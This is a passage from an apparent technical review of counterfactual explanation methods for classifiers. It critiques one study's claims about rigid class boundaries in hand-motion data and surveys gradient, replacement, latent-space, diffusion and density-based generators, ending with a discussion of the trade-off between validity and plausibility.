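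Gemou and colleagues studied a distance-limited gradient search rather than swaps, so their result applies to swaps only by analogy. Accuracy also stayed almost constant in their experiment, so the result cannot explain a negative correlation by itself. That explanation also requires classifiers to be better at separating classes that lie further apart. Zaidi and colleagues could check this by comparing rigidity with the distance between unedited prototypes, which they do not report.

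### What the pooled validity measures

Zaidi and colleagues interpret the pooled validity of a pair as its reachability on the data manifold, because replacement-based generators supply most of the attempts. They do supply 90% of them (810 of 900). But on the rigid pairs they supply few of the successes. For T1–T4, the contributions are

$$0.45 \times 0.04 + 0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.87 + 0.05 \times 0.93 \approx 0.02 + 0.09 .$$

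NEPO and Residual, the two generators that are supposed to leave the manifold, therefore account for about 0.09 of the total of 0.11. Replacement alone has a validity of only 0.025 on this pair, so the boundary is even more rigid for on-manifold edits than for all edits pooled.

The weighting also depends on the number of retrieval rules, which is arbitrary. With three rules instead of nine, and each generator's success rate unchanged, the pooled validity of T1–T4 would have been 0.24. This choice affects the size of the weights more than their order. Ranking the pairs by the replacement-based generators alone gives almost the same correlation with accuracy, about −0.38.

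Averaging over nine retrieval rules may understate how often replacement can succeed, because someone who needs a single counterfactual can try all nine and keep one that works. Zaidi and colleagues report the average but not how often at least one rule worked. On T1–T3, GACP succeeded in about 20 of 405 attempts, one per rule for each of 45 combinations of fold and prototypes. Trying all nine rules would therefore have worked for between 7% of combinations, if the successes clustered as closely as possible, and 44%, if each fell on a different combination.

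Each gradient-based generator made 45 attempts per pair, but probably only 15 were distinct, one for each of three source prototypes in each of five folds. NEPO and Residual probably ignore the target prototype, so the three attempts from the same source prototype would give the same result. This would explain why all 30 of their validities are multiples of 1/15 (allowing for rounding), which would be an unlikely coincidence if all 45 attempts were distinct.

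The edits also seem to have gone in only one direction, although the weight of an edge is defined to pool attempts from A to B with attempts from B to A. Nine prototype combinations already account for all 900 attempts, and the reverse direction would need another 900. A boundary that is rigid from peg to cube could be easier to cross from cube to peg.

Each validity value is uncertain because it comes from 15 attempts. NEPO's validity of 0.33 on T1–T3 represents five successes, and even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 58%. Residual failed about half the time on T1–T2 and on T4–T5, where its validity was 0.47. The gradient-based group therefore reaches most classes most of the time, with clear exceptions. NEPO penalises large and jerky edits, so its failures may come from those penalties rather than from the lack of a gradient to follow.

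### How far the successful edits strayed

Zaidi and colleagues define plausibility as the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance, which would make higher values better. But they tabulate the distance itself under that name, so lower values are better. Their formula for the closest prototype has a similar slip, because as printed it picks the prototype with the lowest similarity.

Only one pair, T1–T3, has distances reported for individual generators. NEPO's successful edits have distances near 50, and GACP's near 6. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that a gradient-based generator can cross a rigid boundary far from real examples of the target class.

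Residual seems to behave differently. On T1–T3 there are about 75 successful edits, counting repeated attempts as the pooled validity does: 36 from Residual, 15 from NEPO and 24 from the two replacement-based generators. Their mean distance is 15.9. If NEPO's edits lie at 50 and the replacement-based ones at 6, then Residual's must average about 8:

$$\frac{75 \times 15.9 - 15 \times 50 - 24 \times 6}{36} \approx 8 .$$

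Residual's edits crossed a rigid boundary in 80% of attempts and ended almost as close to the target class as GACP's did. This does not fit the claim that gradient-based generators cross rigid boundaries only by leaving the manifold. But it does not prove that Residual's edits are realistic, because shrinking the remainder moves a recording towards what all the movements share, and an average movement that nobody makes can still have a small Mahalanobis distance.

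The mean distances of different pairs are also hard to compare, because they mix the generators in different proportions. NEPO and Residual account for about 80% of the successful edits on T1–T4 but only 14% on T2–T5. If their edits landed at a distance of 20 on every pair, and the replacement-based ones at 3, the mean would be about 17 on T1–T4 and 5 on T2–T5. Edits on T1–T4, the rigid pair, would then look less plausible even though each generator's edits were equally distant on both pairs.

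The mix of gradient-based and replacement-based edits does not explain the whole difference. The gradient-based edits on T2–T5 could average a distance of at most 22, even if every replacement-based edit there had a distance of zero. On T1–T4, the gradient-based edits average about 28 if the replacement-based ones have distances near 6, as on T1–T3. However, distance does not always rise with rigidity. T2–T3 and T1–T5 have the same mean distance of 8.5, but mean validity is more than three times as high on T1–T5.

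The distances cover only successful edits, so they leave out nearly everything the replacement-based generators produced at rigid boundaries. Those failed edits can also be implausible. On T1–T2, for example, GACP-Context produced oscillating finger joints without changing the label.

These results come from one dataset and one classifier design. Zaidi and colleagues did not vary the number of prototypes, the retrieval rules or the distance measure, and leave that sensitivity analysis to future work.

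### What "no in-distribution path" could mean

Zaidi and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that the replacement-based generators "fail where no in-distribution path exists". GACP crossed the T1–T3 boundary about 20 times at a distance near 6, which is about the average distance for T5–T6, a much more porous pair. On T5–T6, GACP succeeded in 2% of attempts and GACP-Context, which chooses pieces differently, succeeded in 54%, so a test with GACP alone would have made the boundary look rigid.

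A generator that can replace any amount of a recording can always end up with a complete recording from the target class, so failures on this scale probably reflect a limit on how much the generators could replace. Zaidi and colleagues do not state the limit, so a reader cannot tell whether a rigid boundary would have become porous if the generators had been allowed to replace, say, another tenth of a second.

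A search can fail to find a counterfactual even when one exists, as Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) showed for credit decisions in *Prediction without Preclusion*. They listed every combination of features that a person could reach through permitted changes, ran the classifier on each one, and compared the results with those of the generator DiCE. On data from 5,842 people, DiCE found no counterfactual for 42.7% of those whom one model had turned down: 21.1% who could have got a different decision and 21.6% who could not. Kothari and colleagues call a failure to find an existing counterfactual a blindspot, and they name searching only among observed data points as one of its causes.

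Listing every possibility works for features with a few values each but not for 3,000 continuous readings. The method in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) instead expresses the classifier and the permitted changes as a system of inequalities and proves that the system has no solution anywhere in a region. This method requires a linear classifier and an exact definition of the permitted changes. Zaidi and colleagues have neither, because their classifiers are recurrent networks and "in-distribution" has no precise boundary in their experiment.

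The word "path" is also ambiguous. The experiment tested only end points, not whether a series of realistic windows leads from one movement to the other.

For hands, such a series almost certainly exists. If somebody wearing the glove touches thumb to fingertip and then reaches for a peg without stopping, a 1.5-second window can slide along the recording one reading at a time. It begins with only the fingertip movement, and 150 readings later it contains only the reach for the peg. Every window in between is real and starts a hundredth of a second after the previous one. The dataset has no such windows because participants did each task in a separate block and rested the hand on a pad between sequences. Whether the series exists therefore depends on whether "in-distribution" means possible for a hand or similar to the six labelled tasks.

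### Paths through real examples

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, turned the idea of a realistic path into a definition that a program can check. Their method treats every training example as a node and connects two examples if they are no more than a distance $\epsilon$ apart. The cost of a connection is

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \|x_i - x_j\| ,$$

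where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated density of the data halfway between them. Long steps and steps through sparse regions therefore cost more. FACE looks for the cheapest route from the input to any example that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. Every stop on the route is a real example, including the last. On handwritten digits, a route from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing zeros.

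This definition of reach has no edit budget, so the final example can differ from the input in every feature as long as the steps between them are short. A pair of movements could be rigid for GACP but reachable for FACE if many small changes add up to a large one. The opposite can also happen, because a single swap might cross a gap that FACE could not.

FACE's answer depends on $\epsilon$, the longest step allowed. In the two-feature example, the real examples of the two classes are 3.2 apart, so a route between them exists only if $\epsilon$ is at least 3.2. Poyiadzi and colleagues found the same sensitivity on artificial data. When they connected each point to its two nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.25, FACE found no counterfactual. It found a good one with four neighbours and a distance of 0.35, and a bad one with ten neighbours and a distance of 0.80. For hand recordings,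 differences in timing would make $\epsilon$ harder to choose.

A gap in the examples may also be an accident of which examples somebody collected. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, replaced the network of examples with a learned estimate of the data's density. Their program then plans a route made of straight segments that may turn anywhere, and it minimises

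$$\int -\log p(\gamma(t))\, \|\gamma'(t)\|\, dt$$

along the route $\gamma$. The route can cross a region without training examples if the model expects data there. With a density model based on bell curves, no region has a density of exactly zero, so some route always exists and the question becomes how much it costs. Rigidity would then be a matter of degree, without any need to declare that a path does or does not exist.

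*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a path to construct the counterfactual itself. A network trained to produce realistic pictures generates a path from the input image to a real image of the target class. The method then repeatedly moves the end of the path back to the point nearest the input that still has the target label. The search starts from an image that already has the target label and gradually moves closer to the input, whereas GACP starts from the input and may run out of permitted changes before the label flips.

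### Connection on the far side of the boundary

FACE asks whether realistic steps lead from the input to the counterfactual. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, ask whether the counterfactual is connected to real examples of its new class. They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if there is a continuous path $h$ from a correctly classified training example $a$ to $e$ along which the label never changes:

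$$h(0) = a, \qquad h(1) = e, \qquad f(h(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for all } t \in [0, 1] .$$

An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket where the classifier gives the target label but which isn't connected to any training example of that class. To find such pockets, Laugel and colleagues scattered points around each input, out as far as the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They linked neighboring points that had the target label, then checked which groups connected to a training example, widening the search when necessary. Across five combinations of dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of inputs had an unjustified pocket nearby. They then tested three counterfactual generators on inputs where these pockets made up at least a quarter of the nearby target region. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified, depending on the generator and the data.

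A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. In the two-feature example, the gradient edit ended on the boundary at (−1.8, 0.6), off the line of real data. A slightly larger edit would cross the boundary and be valid. Because the boundary is straight, a straight line would then connect the edited point to the real example at (2, 0) without leaving the target class. The edit would therefore be justified, even though nothing in the data resembles it.

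The same can happen in deep networks. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) altered a photograph of a revolver until an image classifier labelled it "golf ball", then looked for a path to a real photograph of a golf ball. When they blended the two images directly, the classifier did not recognise some of the intermediate images as a golf ball. They adjusted the worst of these until the classifier was confident again, and repeated this for the smaller drops in confidence that remained. This produced a path of images from the real ball to the altered revolver that the classifier confidently labelled "golf ball".

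Paths between a real and an altered image were less direct than those between two real images. Across 5,000 pairs of each kind, the classifier's highest error along a direct blend averaged 5.82 between a real and an altered image, and 2.27 between two real ones. But Laugel and colleagues' definition allows a path to bend as much as needed, so NEPO's edits on T1–T3 could count as justified even at a Mahalanobis distance of 50 from the nearest prototype.

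## Methods that combine gradients with real data or a learned manifold

Most of the generators that Zaidi and colleagues compared are either gradient-based or replacement-based. Other methods combine the two approaches by following a gradient while also using real examples of the target class or a model that has learned what real data look like. Their edits are usually more plausible than those of a plain gradient search, but most of these methods make larger edits, need more computation or depend on a generative model that can be wrong.

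### Pulling the search towards real examples

Kostrzewa and colleagues keep the basic gradient loop and add a reward for resembling real members of the target class. For a series $X$ with $T$ time steps and $d$ channels, their method minimises

$$\frac{\|X'-X\|_2^2}{dT} + \frac{\|X'-X\|_1}{dT} + \lambda\left(\max(0,\ \tau - p(X')) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{Y} \text{DTW}^{\gamma}(X', Y)\right) .$$

The first two terms keep the edit small and concentrated. The third falls to zero once the target class's probability $p(X')$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The last is the average time-warping distance to the $k$ target-class examples nearest the original input. By default, $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$.

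Ordinary dynamic time warping takes the cheapest alignment of two series, so it has no derivative where two alignments tie. The smoothed version, soft-DTW, replaces the minimum of the alignment costs $a_i$ with

$$-\gamma \log \sum_i e^{-a_i/\gamma} .$$

For two alignments with total distances of 1 and 2, this gives 0.69 when $\gamma = 1$ and almost exactly 1 when $\gamma = 0.1$. Every alignment contributes to the result, so the search can always compute a derivative.

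Kostrzewa and colleagues compared their method with Glacier and M-CELS on eight datasets. They used all three methods to explain the same type of convolutional network, but Glacier could handle only the six single-channel datasets.

| Dataset | Validity: soft-DTW | Glacier | M-CELS | Manhattan distance: soft-DTW | Glacier | M-CELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.226 | 9.87 | 4.06 | 1.50 |
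| TwoLeadECG | 1.000 | 0.233 | 0.970 | 1.45 | 0.484 | 0.245 |
| GunPoint | 0.975 | 0.000 | 0.425 | 4.48 | 0.639 | 0.129 |
| Earthquakes | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.174 | 49.0 | 8.53 | 6.77 |
| Coffee | 1.000 | 0.455 | 1.000 | 5.98 | 9.18 | 0.527 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 1.000 | 0.023 | 0.466 | 0.869 | 0.307 | 0.178 |
| Cricket | 1.000 | – | 0.194 | 476 | – | 54.4 |
| Epilepsy | 1.000 | – | 0.272 | 68.1 | – | 14.8 |

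An edit counts as valid here if it changes the label at all. CBF, Cricket and Epilepsy have more than two classes, so some valid edits on them may have reached a class other than the target.

The distances include failed edits, which are often small, so they make Glacier and M-CELS look too good. TwoLeadECG and Coffee allow a fairer comparison because M-CELS nearly always succeeded there. On these two datasets, the soft-DTW edits were about 6 and 11 times as large as those of M-CELS by Manhattan distance, and 1.8 and 2.7 times as large by Euclidean distance. They were also much closer to the target class in time-warping distance, which the method optimises. An isolation forest, which the method does not optimise for, accepted all of the soft-DTW edits on both datasets but only 88% and 64% of the M-CELS edits. The soft-DTW method therefore seems to produce edits that are more plausible but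 also larger.

Another drawback is the amount of computation. For a hand window of 150 readings, comparing one joint with one neighbour involves 150 × 150 = 22,500 pairs of readings. With ten neighbours, that becomes 225,000 pairs per joint at every step of the search, and doubling the window length would quadruple the number.

When Kostrzewa and colleagues raised the number of neighbours, $k$, from 5 to 20, the edits became longer and less plausible. One possible reason is that a larger group contains more varied patterns, and an edit pulled towards all of them may not closely resemble any of them.

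### Learning how much of a neighbour to blend in

CELS, and its multichannel version M-CELS, use the gradient to decide how far each reading should move towards the nearest unlike neighbour $n$. The edited value at time step $t$ is

$$x'_t = (1-\theta_t)\,x_t + \theta_t\,n_t ,$$

where the weight $\theta_t$ runs from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (copy the neighbour). As *M-CELS* describes, the loss has three parts. One rewards a change of class, one penalises large total weight, and one penalises squared differences between neighbouring weights so that the edit forms smooth stretches.

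By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'_t}\,(n_t - x_t) .$$

A reading can therefore only move towards the neighbour's value, and it stays fixed where the two recordings agree. This rules out values such as a grade average of 8.4. But a hand window would still have up to 3,000 weights to adjust, so individually plausible values could combine into an implausible recording. This may explain why the isolation forest classed 36% of the M-CELS edits on Coffee as outliers, even though all of them were valid.

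The low validity is harder to explain. Setting every weight to 1 returns the neighbour itself, and the classifier was 100% accurate on CBF, so a valid edit was almost certainly available for every input. Yet M-CELS found one for only 22.6% of inputs. The penalty on total weight may have kept the weights too low, or the search may have got stuck.

*Info-CELS* (2024) extends CELS and aims to make every edit valid. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the validity of Info-CELS was often close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets. They also point out that blending, like copying, goes wrong when the neighbour's pattern occurs at a different time. For example, an equal blend of two hand-closing movements that happen at different times would show the hand half-closing twice.

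### Following the gradient inside a generative model

A generative model learns to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into something that resembles real data. A gradient search can adjust the code $z$ instead of the input. If $g$ is the generator and $f$ the target class's score, each step is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(g(z)) .$$

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, worked out what such a step does to the input. For a small step size $\eta$,

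$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla f(x) ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. A plain gradient step is the same without $JJ^{\top}$. This factor multiplies each direction by the square of how far the generator stretches it. The generator barely stretches directions in which the data hardly vary, so the step hardly moves in those directions.

In the two-feature example, suppose the generator is $g(z) = (2z_1,\ 0.1z_2)$, which matches the data's spread along the line and a thickness of 0.1 across it. Then $JJ^{\top}$ multiplies the gradient's first component by 4 and its second by 0.01, so the gradient $(1, 3)$ becomes $(4, 0.03)$. The edit that reaches the boundary is about $(1.96, 0.015)$. It ends 0.015 off the line, compared with 0.6 for the plain gradient edit, but is three times as long.

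Dombrowski and colleagues proved this for normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn simple random noise into data. As the data get thinner in the normal directions, the multiplier in those directions goes to zero, if the flow's distribution closely fits the real one. Their result also covers autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs, image generators trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones), but only if the generator can produce all the real data.

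They tested the idea on points along a helix, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance was 2.34 for the plain search and 0.01 for the latent search.

The plausible edits from the latent search can be larger or smaller than those from the plain search, depending on how one measures distance. Turning the hair blond in photographs of faces took an average Euclidean distance of 2.84 with the plain search and 19.10 with the latent search. Turning a handwritten 4 into a 9 took 2.54 and 4.82, respectively. When Dombrowski and colleagues measured distance in the latent space instead, the order reversed. For faces, the plain edits were 474 from the original and the latent edits were 138.

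The generator can also introduce errors of its own. Autoencoders and GANs need less memory than flows, whose layers each have as many dimensions as the image, but they may not reproduce the original exactly. In one example, a GAN failed to reproduce a person's arm before the search had changed anything, and the edits then altered the backgrounds too.

### Holes in the learned manifold

The proof by Dombrowski and colleagues concerns steps that leave the surface, so it does not rule out steps along the surface into a region without data. The edit in the two-feature example ended at about $(-0.04, 0.015)$, in the middle of the gap between the two classes. The generator models all the data as one bell-shaped cloud, so it assigns the highest likelihood to the empty middle.

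Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that a more flexible model can fail in the same way. They trained a normalising flow on a curved surface with a hole. The flow represented the hole poorly, and the latent searches went straight through it.

Their remedy makes steps into empty regions expensive. They use a variational autoencoder, whose decoder gives both an average output $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ that grows away from the training data. With $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ as the derivatives of these two outputs, the cost of moving depends on

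$$M(z) = J_\mu^{\top} J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top} J_\sigma .$$

The search multiplies the gradient by $M^{-1}$, which shrinks movement in directions where the output or its uncertainty changes quickly. It then rescales every step to the same length, so $M$ affects only the direction.

Pegios and colleagues compared this search with plain latent steps on census records, where the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

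| Steps | Validity: plain latent | Adjusted | Distance to nearest training example: plain latent | Adjusted | Manhattan distance from original: plain latent | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 1.44 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 3.65 | 1.80 |

After 150 steps, the adjusted search nearly matched the plain search in validity, and its edits were closer to both real data and the original. Its main drawback was the extra computation. But the plain search kept going after most labels had changed, which made its edits longer than necessary. Stopping each search as soon as the label changed would make the distance comparison fairer.

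In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) drop the distance penalty and follow the latent gradient only until the score reaches its target. They note that methods with a penalty do not guarantee the desired score. Their own loop may not reach it either, and they suggest limiting the number of steps, partly to exclude edits that have become unrecognisable.

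### Replacing the latent gradient with a learned flow

Latent searches can also stall. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *LeapFactual* that with many classes, the route to the target class may pass through regions that belong to other classes, where the gradient of the target's score can almost vanish. A search that reaches the target class usually stops just past the classifier's boundary, where an image labelled "6" may still lack the features of a real 6.

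LeapFactual learns a direction of travel instead. In training, it draws a random noise vector $z_0$ and the latent code $z_1$ of an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$. It then picks a point between them,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1 ,$$

adds a little noise, and trains a network to predict the direction $z_1 - z_0$ from $z_t$, $t$ and $c$. This technique is called flow matching. Following the predicted directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ turns noise into a code for class $c$, and following them backwards turns the code into noise.

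LeapFactual makes a counterfactual by first running the flow backwards with the current label, which removes information about the class but keeps the rest, such as the handwriting style. It then runs the flow forwards with the target label. A full pass in each direction would replace all the class information, so the method takes many partial passes until the label changes. Extra passes can then push the image further into the target class.

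On handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues compared it with a latent gradient search that used the same autoencoder:

| | Latent gradient | LeapFactual | With extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share classified as the target digit | 0.828 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Relative change in stroke thickness | 0.172 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Relative change in area | 0.248 | 0.167 | 0.230 |

LeapFactual reached the target class more often and changed the digit's shape less. The extra passes raised validity only slightly and removed much of the advantage in area.

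Cao and colleagues tested the extra passes on galaxy images. They trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, made counterfactuals for it, labelled them with their target classes and added them to the training set. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while those made with extra passes raised it to 82.4%. Many edits that stopped at the classifier's boundary were probably poor examples of their target class.

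LeapFactual needs only the classifier's labels, not its derivative. But the flow learns from those labels, so each new classifier needs a new flow, and training takes more compute as the latent code gets longer.

### Guided denoising

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, a program adds noise to the original photograph and lets the model remove it step by step while steering towards the target class. If $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ the noise that the model predicts and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ the variance of the noise at step $t$, the standard way of steering is to use

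$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) .$$

The denoising model moves the image towards realistic photographs, and the classifier's gradient moves it towards class $y$. An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradient may be unreliable. To address this, an older method, DiME, estimates a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual.

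In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) introduce C-VCE, which builds the classifier into the denoising network. C-VCE predicts attributes such as "smiling" inside the network, where users can change them. At every step, a mask calculated from a gradient lets the relevant regions change and pulls everything else back towards the original.

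In a test that added smiles to faces, C-VCE changed the label in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for an earlier diffusion method, L-DVCE. C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. When Oueslati and colleagues strengthened L-DVCE's guidance until every label changed, its score on a measure where higher means less realistic rose from about 12 to more than 24, and white patches appeared on the faces.

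The conflict between reach and plausibility was sharper when the target was a beard on a woman's face, a rare combination in the dataset. L-DVCE changed the label in 74.8% of cases, often by adding artificial-looking facial hair. C-VCE succeeded in only 1.3% and left the face largely unchanged in the other cases. This pattern of failure resembles a rigid boundary, although C-VCE copies nothing from real examples. Bearded women exist, so the failures reflect the dataset's photographs rather than what is possible.

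### Forbidding or penalising low density

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, make plausibility a condition that every edit must meet:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_1 \quad \text{such that } h(x') = y \ \text{ and } \ \hat p_y(x') \ge \delta .$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\hat p_y$ is the estimated density of the target class, and $\delta$ is the lowest density allowed. The density estimate is a mixture of Gaussians. For a single Gaussian, the density condition limits the Mahalanobis distance from its centre.

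For simple classifiers such as linear models and decision trees, a program can solve this problem exactly for each cloud and keep the closest result. Any edit it returns is guaranteed to meet both conditions, though "plausible" here means plausible under the estimated density.

Artelt and Hammer found that the condition raised the density on all five of their datasets. It also raised the median Manhattan distance. For linear classifiers, this distance grew by a factor of about 2 on house prices, 3 on handwritten digits and nearly 10 on wines. Computation took little longer (for example, 70 milliseconds per input instead of 30). Some of the extra distance may come from a strict threshold. Artelt and Hammer set $\delta$ to the median density of the training examples, and if these all belonged to the target class, about half of them would have failed the test.

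A strict enough density condition can make the classifier irrelevant. In the two-feature example, let the target class again have its centre at $(2, 0)$ and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and allow a Mahalanobis distance of at most 0.9. The closest permitted point to $(-2, 0)$ is $(0.2, 0)$. It is valid whatever the leftover weight on $x_2$, so that weight no longer affects the edit. Artelt and Hammer proved more generally that if two classifiers make no errors on the data distribution, their plausible counterfactuals are the same. On digits, a linear model and a decision tree gave visibly different edits without the density condition and nearly identical ones with it.

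Their method does not cover deep networks. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) handles these by using a penalty instead of a strict condition. Its method, PLACE, searches an autoencoder's latent space and adds $-\log p_F(z' \mid y)$ to the loss, where a normalising flow estimates the density $p_F$ of the target class. On handwritten digits, PLACE and two older latent methods all reached 100% validity. PLACE had a higher log density than the other two (−121, compared with −134 and −136), but its edits were about 15% longer.

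On faces, the density score was misleading. The older method REVISE had the best log density (−1,909, compared with −1,951 for PLACE) but by far the least realistic images. It scored 443 on a standard measure of image realism, where lower is better, and PLACE scored 124.

With density scores, as with the Mahalanobis distance, the centre of a class can score best even if it resembles no member of the class. With 3,000 uncorrelated features, the centre of a bell-shaped class has a log density about 1,500 higher than a typical member's. A density penalty keeps pushing the edit towards that centre, whereas a density threshold has no effect once the edit meets it. Lenkiewicz and colleagues do not say whether something similar explains the REVISE result.

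### Learning a policy that outputs the edit

All the methods so far run a new search or series of steps for each input. Li and colleagues train a network, called the actor, to produce the edit in a single pass. The actor receives an input's latent code, its current label and the target class, and returns a new code that an autoencoder turns into a time series. The reward is 1 if the classifier assigns the result to the target class and 0 otherwise.

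This reward has no useful derivative, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. The actor then follows the critic's gradient, with a penalty for distance:

$$-Q(z, z') + \lambda\left(0.5\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2\right) ,$$

where $Q$ is the predicted reward, $z'$ the new code and $x'$ the decoded series. The method therefore needs only the classifier's labels, and the gradient it follows belongs to the critic.

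The policy's mean validity across 13 single-channel datasets was 0.95, with most between 0.8 and 1, while Glacier's validity fell to zero on some of them. The policy's edits scored consistently low on three outlier tests, averaging about 0.15 on the isolation forest's scale from 0 to 1. The edits were larger than those of Info-CELS and Wachter's method in Manhattan and Euclidean distance, because the decoder spreads a change across the whole series. The largest change to any single reading was about the same as for Info-CELS.

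Training the policy takes 50,000 steps, which is wasteful for a dataset like Coffee, with 28 test series. But on the largest datasets, with a thousand or more test series, it had the lowest total running time of all the methods.

The autoencoder alone is not enough to make the edits plausible. Li and colleagues also trained a version that could not store and reuse its earlier attempts. It used the same decoder, and its valid edits were about as close to the originals, but their outlier scores were noticeably higher. The full method's edits on GunPoint still had some distortions, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder. The actor also produces each edit in one pass, so it does not keep searching when an edit fails to change the label.

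## Is there a trade-off between reaching any class and staying plausible?

Reaching the target class conflicts with staying plausible only if the edit must also be small. Without a limit on size, a generator can return a real peg recording that the classifier labels correctly. The edit size below which the two goals conflict depends on the input, the classifier and the target class.

### The argument and its premises

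The argument for a trade-off has four premises:

1. A valid edit must cross the decision boundary.
2. The shortest way across usually leaves the data manifold.
3. Between distant classes, every way across that stays on the manifold is long.
4. The edit budget allows the short route but not the long one.

A method must then give up either validity or plausibility.

The conclusion follows, but premise 4 is true only for some budgets. Let $D_{\text{valid}}$ be the length of the shortest valid edit and $D_{\text{both}}$ the length of the shortest edit that is both valid and plausible. Let $D_{\text{NUN}}$ be the distance to the nearest real example that the classifier correctly assigns to the target class. That example is itself valid and plausible, so

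$$D_{\text{valid}} \le D_{\text{both}} \le D_{\text{NUN}} .$$

If the budget is below $D_{\text{valid}}$, no valid edit exists. If it is between $D_{\text{valid}}$ and $D_{\text{both}}$, valid edits exist but all of them are implausible. Once the budget reaches $D_{\text{both}}$, at least one edit is both valid and plausible.

In the two-feature example, the shortest edit from $(-2, 0)$ to the boundary is 0.63 long. If every point on the line counts as plausible, the shortest plausible edit is 2 long, so reaching the other class conflicts with staying plausible for budgets from 0.63 to 2. The nearest real example of the other class is 3.6 away. If the classes were at −20 and 20, the two goals would conflict for budgets from 0.67 to 20.

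Budgets exist because a counterfactual that differs from the input everywhere explains little. The trade-off is therefore among small changes, validity and plausibility, and any two are easy to achieve together. A plain gradient edit can be small and valid, a barely changed recording is small and plausible, and the nearest unlike neighbour is valid and plausible.

### How often the shortest edit is implausible

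Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 has good support for neural networks with many inputs, whose gradients point mostly off the data manifold, but weaker support for small tables of data. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) measures how much longer an edit becomes when it must also be plausible. An older method, MAPOCAM, searches a grid of permitted feature values for the closest valid edit. The paper's own method, P2CE, runs a similar search but rejects any edit that an isolation forest flags as an outlier.

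Both methods were tested on 50 people from each of three datasets, using a logistic regression classifier and allowing at most three features to change. Distance is the average change per numeric feature, in standard deviations. A second, stronger forest, fitted to different data, was then used to check the results for outliers.

| Dataset | Distance: closest edit | Distance: closest plausible edit | Outliers: closest edit | Outliers: closest plausible edit |
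|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0% | 0% |
| Taiwan (card defaults) | 0.274 | 0.276 | 8% | 6% |
| Adult (income) | 0.138 | 0.171 | 16% | 2% |

On German Credit, requiring edits to be plausible did not make them longer. On Adult, it made the average edit 24% longer, but the increase was probably very uneven. If only the eight or so people whose closest edit was an outlier got longer edits, each of those edits grew by about 0.2, more than the length of an average edit.

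The share of edits that are outliers also depends on the classifier. When de Oliveira and colleagues ran MAPOCAM on Adult with three measures of edit size instead of one, 14% of its edits were outliers when the classifier was made of decision trees and 58% when it was a neural network. These results are weak evidence about hand recordings, because the grid keeps each feature within a sensible range and Adult has only eight features, so there are few ways to leave the manifold.

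Gemou and colleagues tested the premise in the internal representations of several pretrained networks. They sorted the results of their distance-limited gradient search into label changes that ended near examples of the target class, label changes that ended far from any, and failures to change the label. The share of searches that ended near target-class examples closely followed the overall success rate, so a successful search usually ended near real data. However, a point in a network's internal representation need not correspond to any possible image or text, so even an edit that ends near real examples there may have no realistic counterpart.

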